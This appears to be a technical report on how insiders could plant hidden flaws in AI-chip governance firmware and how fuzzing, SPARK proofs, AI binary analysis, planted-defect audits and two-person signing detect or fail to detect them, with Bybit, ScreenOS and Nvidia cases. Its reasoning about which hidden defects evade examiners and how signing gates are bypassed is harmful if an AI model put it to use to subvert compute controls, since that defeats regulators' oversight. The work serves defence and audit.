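A fuzzer automatically generates inputs, runs the program on them and builds further inputs from those that reach new code. Most fuzzers look for crashes, so they are good at finding deliberate bugs of the kind that honest developers also make by mistake. *ROSA* (2025) notes that such a bug gives its author more plausible deniability than a backdoor does, but that established tools can detect it.

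A backdoor may not crash the program, so a fuzzer needs another way to detect it. Lily, a tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, looks for new and unusual combinations of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. One historical release of a file server contained a backdoor that gave the attacker control of the server through a user name containing a smiley face. Lily narrowed the 1,407 changed lines in that release to seven suspicious ones.

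Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 50 backdoored and 50 clean releases of 13 programs, with 20 ten-minute runs on each. Lily detected the backdoor in 83% of runs on backdoored releases and raised a false alarm in 4.3% of runs on clean ones. Detection rates ranged from 39% to 100% across programs, mostly because of differences in the harness, the code that feeds inputs to the program. In a related measurement on individual changes, fuzzing reached on average only about a third of the lines it could have tested. A chip maker should check how much of its licence code the fuzzer runs.

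The researchers left closed source firmware out of the experiment because they lacked its source and history, though they say companies could use Lily internally. Firmware without an operating system makes no system calls, so Lily would need a different signal. Dana's change would still be hard to spot, because a chip that accepts a used licence then computes as usual.

A fuzzer can better detect faults in governance firmware by comparing it with a small reference program, written from the published licence rules and independently of the firmware. The fuzzer sends the same sequences of licences to both, and any disagreement counts as a failure. Dana's change would fail the first time the fuzzer offered the same licence twice at renewal. The author of the reference program should not be one of the firmware's developers, who might put the same flaw in both.

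### Formal proof and Nvidia's use of SPARK

A test covers some inputs, but a formal proof covers all of them. Developers write a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a program called a prover tries to show that the code can never violate it. Petrie's conditions for accepting a licence (chip ID d′, number n′, allowance c) on a chip with ID d and highest used number n translate directly into a specification, with c_max as the largest reasonable allowance:

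- If the chip accepts a licence, then d′ = d, n′ > n, 0 < c ≤ c_max, and the regulator's signature is valid.

The proof must cover every possible licence, including the single 64-bit value that random testing would almost certainly miss, so a hidden exception for that value would make the proof fail.

However, the proof covers only what the specification says, and only the code to which it applies. If the developers attach this one to the start-up check and forget the renewal code, Dana's change passes. A broader specification would catch it:

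- Cycles used so far ≤ the sum of the allowances of all the different valid licences for this chip

Renewing with a used licence would add to the meter without adding to the sum, so the chip could exceed its total. Firmware that never computes also meets the requirement that the chip stay within its total, so an insider could halt every customer's chips without violating it. The company therefore also has to specify that the chip accepts every licence that meets the conditions and computes while cycles remain.

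Nvidia already has experience with proof through SPARK, a programming language that lets developers write specifications, called contracts, inside the code. *NVIDIA*, a case study from around 2022 by AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, describes a trial in late 2018 in which a small team converted nearly all of two applications from C to SPARK in three months. By mid-2022 Nvidia had more than fifty developers trained in SPARK. It used the language in many parts of its GPU firmware, including the code that authenticates the firmware image, and in parts of the boot ROM, the permanent code that runs first.

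Most of the managers quoted in the study wanted SPARK to prove the absence of run-time errors, such as writing outside a block of memory. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), a summary of a talk by two Nvidia engineers, still has that emphasis and reports that Nvidia proves this for selected modules. Such a proof does not rule out sabotage, because a licence check that accepts every licence can be free of run-time errors.

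James Xu, a senior manager at Nvidia, told AdaCore that when auditors ask whether they must read the code line by line for overflows and misused pointers, he can answer "Don't bother". That is reasonable for those errors, but an auditor looking for insider subversion should still read the code.

Another Nvidia engineer, Cameron Buschardt, proves that critical parts of an embedded operating system behave exactly as their model requires. A licence check needs this kind of proof, and is probably small enough to make it practical. Neither document mentions governance firmware, and both come from a supplier with a product to sell.

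A proof also depends on the compiler translating the code correctly and the chip executing it correctly. SPARK code can call functions written in other languages, but the prover can't guarantee what those functions return. One of the Nvidia engineers explained in the talk that the company has to test them instead. If the signature check is written in C, the proof of the licence check depends on an ordinary test.

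Nvidia's published SPARK process for safety-critical vehicle software includes a chapter on the prover's assumptions, and an auditor should ask for an equivalent for governance firmware. The auditor should also look for statements in the code that make the prover assume something without proof, and ask who can edit the specification, because an insider who can weaken it could get subverted code past the prover.

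### How well AI models find hidden functions

AI models can now read compiled code, so they can examine a firmware image even when the company doesn't have the source code. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the models find about half of fairly conspicuous backdoors.

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* tested whether language models could detect malicious software updates. The test used new versions of six open-source projects, some with ransomware, a remote-control program or an attack tool added. Each model summarised the changed functions and judged each update. The best model, GPT5 mini, caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its warnings were correct. The 98% figure would be lower if malicious updates were rarer, since they made up three quarters of the test. It implies that the model wrongly flagged roughly 4 of the 98 clean updates.

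Telling the model what was supposed to have changed raised detection from 58% to 64%. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, detection rose from 33% to 60%. Licence checks also rely heavily on cryptography, so a chip maker should give the model its list of approved changes. The method may still be poor at finding subverted governance code. It passes the model only the functions that look most sensitive, such as those that open network connections or read passwords, so it might leave out a function from which an insider has removed a comparison.

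In February 2026, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues reported a harder test in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. The models received compiled programs with no source and no earlier version, and had to point to the function containing the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, locating it 49% of the time. On clean files, the models falsely reported problems 28% of the time. The backdoors were not well hidden, and the researchers thought a skilled person could have found them relatively easily.

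In one of the misses, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact instruction that ran an attacker's commands, but decided it was normal because the program had legitimate reasons to run scripts. It never checked where the commands came from, a mistake that a human analyst in a hurry could also make.

Quesma's later table, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that models with similar detection rates can differ widely in false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean files, while a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% and flagged no clean files. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the zero false alarm rate is based on few clean files.

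Complete firmware images are harder still. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs as Firmware Experts* that models did poorly on them without special help. Their system divides an image among many cooperating AI agents. It inspected about 2.3 times as many files as earlier agent systems and raised about 5.6 times as many alerts, though the extra alerts are useful only if they are correct. Developers have released stronger models since all these tests, so the figures probably understate what a chip maker could achieve today.

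Grabowski and colleagues would want a false alarm rate below 0.001% for practical malware detection, but a company that examines its own releases can tolerate a much higher rate. With twelve releases a year, a 4% rate means one false alarm about every two years, and even 28% means only three or four a year. Missed backdoors are the bigger problem, so a clean result from a model should never replace the other checks.

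### Estimating detection with planted defects

Published figures describe other people's software. A company can measure its own examiners with planted defects, as it can its source reviewers.

To test the examiners, an auditor designs harmless defects and keeps the list secret from them. One defect might make the chip accept a single, specially marked test licence. The auditor builds the defects into test images and signs the images with a test key that customers' chips reject, so a leaked image can't do any harm. The auditor also includes clean images to measure false alarms. The examiners receive all the images as ordinary releases with the usual deadline, because they would look harder if they knew it was a test. Afterwards the auditor accounts for every copy.

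Suppose the auditor plants thirty defects, ten of each kind, with these invented results:

| Kind of defect | Image comparison | Behavioural tests | AI analysis | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that is not in the source | 10 | 4 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Approved change that removes a check | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Approved code that acts on a rare condition | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 of 10 |

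Overall, the examiners caught 22 of 30, or 73%. But an insider who knows the process will choose the rare condition, which gives her a 60% chance of getting through. The company should report the results for each kind separately and judge itself by the worst result.

Ten defects of one kind are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the examiners catch 4 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74% (a 95% confidence interval). Even if they catch all 30 defects of one kind, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The auditor can narrow these ranges by combining several rounds, provided the process has not changed much between them.

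The same exercise gives a rough idea of how many genuine defects remain. If S is the number planted, s the number of those caught, and g the number of genuine defects the examiners found along the way:

- Estimated total of genuine defects = g × S / s

If examiners find 22 of 30 planted defects and 11 genuine ones, the estimated total of genuine defects is 11 × 30 / 22 = 15, so about four remain. This assumes that genuine defects are as easy to find as planted ones. An insider's defects are probably harder to find, because she has had time to study the examiners. An auditor can reduce this difference by hiring specialists to design the planted defects and by using new defects each time.

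### When the company is the insider

All of these safeguards depend on the company wanting to find dishonest code. At Volkswagen, supervisors in the engine department were part of the scheme, which lasted from 2006 to 2015. Adding reviewers, a second build team or more signers would not have helped if they answered to the same managers. Management can give everyone the same instruction, replace those who object, and decide what the examiners see.

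SLSA's controls cannot directly mitigate this threat, but an earlier version of its threat list suggests two reasons to trust a producer anyway. An open-source project may have many active users who would notice bad code, or a company may have a lot to lose in court or in reputation. Volkswagen had a lot to lose and cheated anyway, presumably because its managers did not expect to be caught. It later paid billions of dollars in penalties.

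Outsiders therefore have to be able to catch the company, and they sometimes manage it without the company's help. Michał Kowalczyk, who worked on the backdoor test with Grabowski, belongs to a group that examined the compiled firmware of Polish trains. In 2023 the group reported code that immobilised trains after they had been in workshops run by the manufacturer's competitors. The manufacturer denies planting it. The group was able to examine the firmware because train operators had broken trains and wanted to know why they had failed. The owner of an AI chip may not want a faulty licence check to be found, because the fault may suit them.

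One remedy is to have outsiders review the source code. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, launched a programme called SAFE in 2023. A manufacturer hires a security firm that the programme has approved. The firm reviews the firmware's source in confidence, then publishes a short report with the hash of the reviewed firmware and any unresolved problems. Customers can check that their firmware is the version the firm reviewed, and the manufacturer doesn't have to show each of them its source.

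SAFE is better suited to finding ordinary vulnerabilities than to catching a dishonest manufacturer. The manufacturer pays the reviewer and supplies the source code, which might not be the code used to build the firmware it ships. For governance firmware, the regulator should choose the reviewer, who should rebuild the image from the supplied source and confirm that its hash matches that of the manufacturer's image. The contract should explicitly require the reviewer to check whether the firmware enforces each rule, since a reviewer looking for ways for outsiders to break in could overlook a meter that fails to count. Each new release needs another review, however small the change.

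Government inspectors can go further, because they can demand documents, question employees under oath and take chips from customers' racks without warning. But despite regulators' legal powers, Volkswagen's emissions cheating went undetected for years, because US approval relied largely on laboratory tests that carmakers ran themselves. Inspectors also need expertise that few people have. And foreign customers may suspect that a government with access to the source code will use it to find weaknesses, or ask for its own backdoor.

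The third remedy is to publish the firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for agreements between rival states, which would struggle to find an inspector they all trusted. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that checks or restricts how the chip is used. The processor's design would be fully open source so that every party could audit it. *Part II* of the series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says the design's goals include having no deliberate flaws that would let insiders get around the guarantees, and allowing third parties to verify that the system works as expected.

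The obvious objection to publishing the code is that owners of restricted chips could search it for the single mistake they need, using AI models to speed up the work. The usual reply is that determined attackers can already analyse compiled firmware, as the truck and train researchers did, so secrecy mainly hinders people who would report what they found. A sound licence check should remain secure even if its code is public, provided its keys stay secret.

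That reply is convincing only if the company can fix the flaws that people find. An owner who benefits from a flaw will refuse the update, and he might never have learned of the flaw if the source were closed. As a partial solution, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless the owner regularly installs an update, for example every three months. A flaw would then be usable only for a limited time. Without such a deadline, publishing the code of firmware already in use is risky.

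Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will read it, as the xz backdoor showed, so a regulator should pay people to read it. Chips that outsiders can audit also take time to build. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware with a built-in guarantee processor would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on it. Firmware for existing chips could arrive much sooner, but Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may find it harder to verify on a proprietary chip.

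Until then, a chip maker could publish only the code for the licence check and the meter, which contains few trade secrets, and let an outside reviewer inspect the rest in confidence. The reviewer would have to confirm that nothing in the unpublished code can bypass the published code. The regulator could meanwhile buy chips through ordinary dealers and let their licences run out.

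## What two-person approval at signing protects against

After the examiners finish with version 8 of the GPU firmware, the image goes to the signers. Two-person approval can stop a dishonest signer or someone who has stolen one signer's password. It provides almost no protection against malicious code already in the image unless the approvers have evidence about what the image contains.

### A signing request, step by step

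Companies organise signing differently, but a request for version 8 might go like this:

1. A release manager uploads the image to the signing system. He enters the product, the version number and a link to a ticket, a page in the company's task tracker that describes the release.
2. The signing system computes the image's hash and notifies the approvers.
3. Each approver logs in, usually with a physical security token, reads the request and approves it.
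4. After two approvals, the system sends the hash to a hardware security module (HSM), the tamper-resistant device that holds the private key.
5. The HSM checks that the request is authorised and returns a signature.
6. The system attaches the signature to the image and writes a log entry.

In step 3, an approver might see this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Product | Data-centre GPU firmware |
| Version | 8 |
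| SHA-256 hash | 7c1e…d094 |
| Ticket | Bug fixes and licence-check tidy-up |
| Requested by | Release manager |

The release manager typed or linked everything on this screen except the hash, which doesn't reveal what the file does. An approver could compare that hash with the one from the independent rebuild, but the screen doesn't show the rebuild's hash.

The HSM usually receives only the firmware's hash, so it cannot inspect the code. It checks that the request carries valid credentials and that the key may be used for this purpose. Some HSMs can also check both approvers' credentials. Others rely on the signing software to count approvals, so anyone who controls that software can obtain a signature without either approver.

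The October 2026 theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how much damage an attacker can do through the software that controls access to a signing key. Binance estimated its loss at about $6.3 billion and said it had found no evidence of leaked private keys, according to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026). *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (The Block, 2026) reported that investigators suspected the attackers had access to the exchange's wider signing infrastructure. Binance later said the attackers stole the credentials of an employee who could install new versions of internal services, and used them to enter the service that signs transactions, according to *Binance раскрыла, как хакеры несколько месяцев готовили кражу $6,34 млрд* (Profile, 2026). An auditor of a firmware release process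 should ask which component counts the approvals and who can install software on it.

The log typically records the time, the hash, the key used, and the names of the requester and approvers. It doesn't show whether the approvers looked at anything before they approved.

### The argument that a second approver adds nothing

The argument against relying on dual control has three premises and a conclusion:

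1. The malicious code is in the image before anyone requests a signature.
2. The approvers see the same things whether or not the code is there.
3. The approvers decide only on the basis of what they see.
4. Therefore they are as likely to approve the malicious image as a clean one, however many of them there are.

In symbols, with A for approval by every signer:

- P(A | malicious image) = P(A | clean image)

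Adding a third or a tenth approver may reduce the chance that the company signs a malicious image, because each approver might refuse a request for reasons unrelated to whether the image is malicious. But it would reduce the chance of signing a legitimate image by the same amount.

Dana, the developer who moved the licence check, and a build engineer who alters the image during the build both get their code into the image before the signing request. A signer can instead swap the file after the examination, or submit one that never went through the build system. A colleague who checks where the file came from can help a great deal against such a signer.

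With the screen above, the approvers see the same things whether or not the firmware was altered. This is the premise a company can most easily make false, because it depends on the company's own procedure. If the screen also showed the rebuild's hash, a build engineer's alteration would appear as a mismatch and the approvers could refuse it.

Approvers usually decide only on what they see, but some know more. The head of the firmware team may remember a worrying test result, or know that no release was due this week. Such knowledge could expose an unscheduled release, but it is less useful against malicious code in a scheduled one.

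Designers of signing schemes recognise this limit. Qin and colleagues' threat model covers one compromised signer among several, but excludes the case in which every trusted signer signs malicious code. It relies on code review and build records to deal with an insider who has a valid key. Syed and colleagues note that when a key is divided among several parties, all of them can endorse the same bad request if they trust one compromised approval service.

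### Three valid signatures at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion in this way. On 21 February 2025 it was moving ether, Ethereum's currency, out of a cold wallet, used for long-term storage. Bybit (2025) described this as a routine, scheduled transfer. The wallet required three signatures, and the signers proposed and approved transactions on a website run by another company, Safe.

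Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, and two other executives all had to approve a transfer of ether from one of the company's wallets, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article based on an interview with Zhou. All three signed, and half an hour later the chief financial officer phoned Zhou to tell him that the ether was gone. By signing, they had unknowingly given attackers control of the wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) linked the attackers to the North Korean state.

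The attackers had broken into Safe by compromising a developer's laptop and hijacking login sessions to get past the company's multi-factor authentication, according to Safe's findings reported in *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025). They then altered the code that Safe's website sent to its users' browsers. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the altered code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them approved the transfer, the code sent a different transaction for signature and then restored the original in the website's records.

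DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that Sygnia, which investigated the theft, had so far found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the source code of the website or the wallet. As at SolarWinds, reviewing the source code would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers changed only what users received.

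According to Zhou's account, summarised in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the website displayed a legitimate transaction while the malicious one went to his Ledger, a small device that holds a signing key. Nobody has published a full record of what the signing devices showed. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the two transactions on common wallets and found slight differences, mostly in strings of data that few people could interpret. One field did show that the malicious transaction would run outside code with the wallet's full authority. But Bybit had legitimately approved a similar operation before, so even an attentive signer might have accepted it.

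Rivas and colleagues concluded that the signers had trusted the website and signed blindly. They consider blind signing so likely that designers should plan for it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) finds that cryptocurrency wallets generally have the same weakness because their designers built signing for computers to verify. Users see fragments of a transaction instead of a clear account of what they are authorising.

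Bybit required three people to approve the transaction, but all three relied on the same website, so their checks were not independent. According to Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction, Safe's system stored the original transaction next to a signature made for the malicious one. The two didn't match, so a simple program that compared them could have raised an alarm after the first signature, before the other executives signed. Safe has since added such a check. Rivas and colleagues also suggest that an internal Bybit service that checked every transaction against fixed rules might have prevented the theft.

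A firmware approver is in a weaker position than Bybit's signers were. The signers' devices may have displayed the malicious data in a form they could in theory have decoded. The person who approves version 8 cannot learn anything about Dana's change from the hash, even though the hash is correct and the screen displays it accurately.

### The official driver that removed Nvidia's mining limit

An approved release can also undo a restriction even when no attacker is involved. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers. Nvidia roughly halved the speed at which the card could mine ether to make it less attractive to cryptocurrency miners. It said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware performed a secure handshake to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

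The following month, Nvidia itself released a test version of the driver, numbered 470.05, that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia explained that the driver had accidentally included code for internal development, and withdrew the driver. By then people had copied it and were sharing it online.

The handshake was meant to keep out drivers that outsiders had modified, and this driver was genuine. Nvidia has not said how many people approved the release. A second approver who saw only the name and version number would have had no reason to object, but one who required a mining test could have found the mistake. Because the limit disappeared only in some configurations, the testers would have had to try several.

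The mining limit is a close precedent for governance firmware because it was a manufacturer's own restriction on what customers could do with a chip, although part of it was in a driver, which runs on the computer and not on the card. Petrie thinks an offline licence would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit, since it doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. Leftover development code would be the same danger, however, because developers of a licence check need some way to run chips without real licences. The examiners should confirm that the release image doesn't contain that code.

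### How much risk a second signer removes

The following calculation uses invented rates to compare three insiders. It assumes at first that signers don't examine the image.

Source review catches 40% of malicious changes planted in the source code, and examining the finished image catches 30% of the rest. An independent rebuild catches none, because both sites build from the same source. Therefore, 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of these changes get through.

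A rebuild catches 95% of code planted in the build, and examination catches 30% of the rest, so 3.5% gets through (0.05 × 0.70).

Two-person approval protects against a rogue signer who submits a file that skipped every earlier check. If any given signer has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the risk with one signer is 1%. If two must approve, and an honest one would always refuse the file, both have to be dishonest. If their honesty is independent, the risk is 1% × 1% = 0.01%.

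| Threat | One signer | Two signers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt through the source succeeds | 42% | 42% |
| Attempt through the build succeeds | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Signers are dishonest and can release any file | 1% | 0.01% |

The first two rows apply only if somebody tries, so they can't simply be added to the third. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a developer tries and a 1% chance that a build engineer does, and treat the signer's 1% as a yearly figure too. The approximate yearly risk of a malicious release is then:

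- One signer: (1% × 42%) + (1% × 3.5%) + 1% = 1.455%
- Two signers: (1% × 42%) + (1% × 3.5%) + 0.01% = 0.465%

Dual control is well worth having because the second signer removes about two thirds of the risk. A third signer would reduce the risk only to about 0.455%, because nine tenths of what remains with two signers comes from attacks on the source code, which more signers don't prevent. An insider who can choose her method will attack the source code, where her chance of success is 42% however many people sign.

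The fall from 1% to 0.01% depends on the honest signer refusing the rogue's file, and a blind signer has no reason to refuse it. Let p be the chance that a signer is dishonest, and q the chance that an honest signer approves a dishonest colleague's file:

- Risk with two signers = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first part is the chance that both are dishonest. The second is the chance that exactly one is and that he gets his colleague's approval. With p at 1%:

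| Chance that an honest colleague approves the bad file (q) | Risk with two signers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.8% |

If each signer would approve the other's bad file 50% of the time, adding the second signer gives no net protection. Above 50%, the company is worse off than with one signer, because either of two people could submit a bad file and expect the other to approve it. A company can avoid much of this risk by barring signers from submitting files. The signing system should accept images only from the build system.

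Dishonesty may also be correlated, because two signers may be friends, report to the same manager or owe money to the same person. If each signer has a 1% chance of being dishonest, and a dishonest signer has a 20% chance of being joined by the other, the risk that both are dishonest is 1% × 20% = 0.2%, twenty times the figure for independent signers. If one administrator can reset both signers' passwords and log in as either, the second signature adds no protection against him.

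The earlier checks can be correlated too. The 42% assumes that examiners do as well on the changes reviewers missed as on the ones they caught. The share that gets through rises to 60% if examiners catch only changes that reviewers have already caught, and falls to 30% if they catch only changes that reviewers missed. A company gains more by choosing examiners whose skills differ from its reviewers' than by adding signers.

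### Making approval depend on what the image contains

To protect against code planted earlier, the signing system has to refuse any image that arrives without evidence. For governance firmware, it could enforce these rules:

1. **Origin.** The image comes directly from the build system. Nobody can upload one.
2. **Review.** A signed record from the source repository shows that the required reviewers approved every change since the last release.
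3. **Build.** The build provenance names the reviewed revision and this image's hash. At least one independent rebuild has produced the same hash.
4. **Examination.** A report signed by the examiners names this hash, explains every difference from the previous version and gives the result of each required test.
5. **Approval.** Two people approve this hash after all the evidence has arrived. One of them works for another organisation, and neither wrote, built or submitted the release.
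6. **Refusal.** If a record is missing, unreadable or about a different hash, the system stops. The approvers cannot override it.

These records are all tied to the image's hash, so changing one bit of the image invalidates all of them. Syed and colleagues cite a European payment rule that uses the same principle, requiring the code that authorises an electronic payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes.

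SLSA supports requiring a record for each image. It advises against assuming that an image is official just because the company has configured its systems to let only official builds reach the signers, because such configurations are almost impossible to get right and keep right.

In the earlier version 9 example, the main build skipped the licence meter's countdown. Its hash differed from the rebuild's, so under these rules the system would have refused it before asking anyone to approve it. Version 8, with Dana's change, has valid review records and matching rebuilds, so only the examination report can stop it. The chip would fail a test of a used licence at renewal, so the system refuses to sign version 8 if that test is required, but has no grounds to refuse if nobody thought to require it.

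The rules therefore don't reduce the 42%, which is already the figure when reviewers and examiners have done their work. They ensure that nobody can skip that work, and they prevent a rogue signer from slipping in his own file. To reduce the 42%, the company needs better checks. If the second organisation examined the image itself and caught half of what the company had missed, the figure would fall to 21%.

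The approvers still have a job, which is to judge what a program can't. For version 8 they might see this:

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Independent rebuild | Hash matches |
| Regulator's public key | Unchanged |
| Cycle meter | Unchanged |
| Licence check | Changed: comparison of licence numbers moved to a new function |
| Used-licence test at start-up | Passed |
| Used-licence test at renewal | Not on the list of required tests |

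An approver who reads the last three rows has good reason to ask for another test. A second approver can be useful with this screen because she may ask a question that the first did not.

Each approver should view the evidence on a machine that the signing system's administrators don't control, and should compute the hash from the image itself. Otherwise an attacker could deceive all the approvers by altering one display, as happened at Bybit. Syed and colleagues propose the same check for cryptocurrency withdrawals, with each signer computing the hash from the bytes to be signed rather than accepting one from the requesting system.

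They tested part of their design in a small Python program with artificial data. It refused all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. But when they compromised the component that attests to the customer's instruction, malicious requests passed. A firmware signing system has the same weakness, because someone who can forge an examination report or edit the list of required tests can get a bad image accepted.

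The reviewers, builders and examiners should therefore sign their records with separate keys, and no administrator should control more than one key. Changing a rule should require at least the same approvals as a release. The HSM, or software run by the second organisation, should do the final check, because an administrator could alter an ordinary server to report complete evidence for any image.

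### Signatures from separate organisations

The second organisation can take part in two ways. The easier is for one of its employees to approve requests in the manufacturer's signing system. The manufacturer still runs that system, however, and its management could order staff to bypass the outsider. The stronger way is for the second organisation to hold its own private key, with chips that demand both signatures. The loading rule from verified boot then gains a condition:

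- Load the image only if Verify(manufacturer's public key, H(image), s₁) and Verify(second organisation's public key, H(image), s₂) are both true, and the version is at least the recorded minimum.

If firmware also needs a signature from an outside party, the manufacturer cannot release it alone, even if its whole management is dishonest. The chip's permanent start-up code has to check both signatures, so this is mainly an option for new designs.

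Caliptra, an open-source design for a security component that chip makers can build into their processors, already supports two signatures on its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. Under its specification, the vendor (the company that makes the chip) must sign the component's firmware. The chip can also be set to require a signature from its owner, such as the cloud company that operates it. The component checks each signature against a different key, so an owner that uses this option can hold back an update until its own staff have examined it.

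Owner signatures work well when bad firmware would harm the owner. A cloud company has good reason to reject firmware that would spy on its customers or halt its chips. But when firmware enforces a licence rule, the owner benefits if enforcement fails. It would willingly countersign firmware that failed to count cycles, and it could block the fix by withholding its signature. The robot software scheme of Qin and colleagues, in which each operator decides whose signatures to trust, would have the same problem if used for governance firmware.

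The second key should therefore belong to the regulator, or to an auditor that answers to the regulator. Petrie's suggestion that several regulators sign each licence could also apply to firmware. If any two of three regulators had to countersign a release, one corrupt regulator could neither approve a bad image nor block a good one. The owner could keep its own signature to protect against sabotage, but it could then still veto repairs.

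An outside signature has drawbacks. The outsider has to guard its key as carefully as the manufacturer does, and if it loses the only copy, no chip can receive another update. The outsider also needs staff who understand firmware. A regulator that only reads the manufacturer's examination report and countersigns is relying on the manufacturer's honesty, so it should at least rebuild the firmware itself and run its own tests of each rule.

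### Does a signing gate deter, delay and leave evidence?

Ordinary dual control deters insiders, slows them down and leaves a record even when the second signer approves blindly, but most of these benefits don't require a second signer.

Two-person approval mainly deters the signers. A signer who submits a bad file leaves his name in the log and has to involve a colleague who might report him. Dana's name is already in the source history however many people sign, and she can say that she made a mistake. A second signature could even weaken the earlier checks if it makes reviewers less careful.

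Delaying signing helps only if someone examines the image in the meantime. The xz backdoor was public for weeks, and that time helped only because Freund was running the software and investigated a problem. A week's wait before signing would be valuable if an outside team spent it rebuilding and testing the image.

The log is the most useful part of this defence. If investigators find a malicious image with a valid signature but no log entry, they should suspect a stolen key or a bypassed signing system. If there is an entry, they can concentrate on whoever submitted the file and on the source, the build and the examination. A log provides the same evidence with only one signer, provided that signer can't edit it. A second signer adds a witness, but she can help investigators only if she remembers more than a version number.

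These are good reasons to keep two-person approval, but they don't justify treating it as a check on the code. An auditor should not count it as a way of catching malicious code unless the approvers receive evidence about the firmware image.

### Emergency releases and fatigue

The pressure to skip checks is greatest when attackers are exploiting a security hole and customers want a fix that night. An insider could create this pressure deliberately by planting an obvious bug in one release, waiting for someone to discover it, and hiding the change she really wants in the hurried fix.

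Some checks are fast enough to keep. A rebuild and most automated tests take hours, whereas running a chip to the end of a full-length licence takes days. The company should decide in advance what it may postpone:

- The emergency procedure applies only if the governance code is bit-for-bit identical to that in the last fully examined release.
- Source review, the independent rebuild, the automated tests and the outside approval remain compulsory. Both organisations keep someone on call.
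- The examiners complete the postponed work within a fixed time, such as 14 days.
- The company reports every use of the procedure to the regulator.

The postponed examination still matters because other firmware can interfere with governance code even when nobody has changed that code. If the hole is in the licence check itself, the company should follow the normal procedure and accept the delay. Customers can already exploit the known hole, and a few more days of exposure will probably do less harm than a hastily signed image that introduces a new one.

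Emergency powers tend to grow, and Syed and colleagues warn that a function for pausing a wallet must not quietly become a way to transfer its funds. Qin and colleagues' software has an emergency debugging override that skips the signature check for a single installation. A signing system for governance firmware should have no equivalent, because one image can reach every chip of a model.

Fatigue causes the same problem more slowly. Suppose signers receive forty requests a week, or about 2,000 a year, almost all for internal test builds and perhaps twelve for customer releases. People who have approved hundreds of harmless requests in a row will probably approve the next without reading it. The company can sign test builds automatically, with a test key that customers' chips reject, and ask people to approve only the twelve customer releases.

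The company can also measure how carefully approvers read. With management's agreement, an auditor occasionally submits a faulty request that uses the test key but looks like a customer release. The system should not be able to detect the fault, which could be a change to the cycle meter for which the examiners' explanation makes no sense. The share of these requests that approvers accept gives a rough estimate of q, the chance that an honest signer approves a bad file. If they accept nine out of ten, the company should not count on the second signature to stop a rogue signer.

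## Finding and withdrawing malicious firmware after it is signed

Suppose the signers approve version 8 with Dana's change in it, and weeks later someone notices that a chip accepts the same licence twice. The company cannot withdraw its signature, so version 8 stays valid on a chip until something on that chip changes. The harm depends on how long the flaw stayed hidden and how many owners install the repair.

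### ScreenOS: three years of unauthorised code in official releases

Juniper Networks made NetScreen network devices, which ran an operating system called ScreenOS. Organisations used them for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. In December 2015, Juniper's chief information officer told customers that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS (Worrall, 2015, *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®*). The code could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic or log in as an administrator. Worrall said Juniper had received no reports of attacks that used it.

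Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the history of the changes to Juniper's source code by reverse-engineering dozens of ScreenOS releases. Someone made the first change in 2012, and official releases contained it from about September of that year until December 2015. A second change added a fixed password that gave administrator access. Checkoway and colleagues date the first release with the password to April 2013, whereas CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, dates it to April 2014.

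The 2012 change replaced a constant in Dual EC, the generator that produced the random numbers for VPN keys. Dual EC keeps a secret number s, its state, and uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Writing x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A:

- State: s₁ = x(s₀P)
- Output: r₁ = x(s₁Q), without its first two bytes
- Next state: s₂ = x(s₁P)

The generator is safe as long as nobody knows the number d for which P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can multiply s₁Q by it to get s₁P, and therefore the next state. The two missing bytes leave only 65,536 possibilities to try. The intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another point, presumably one whose d the intruder knew.

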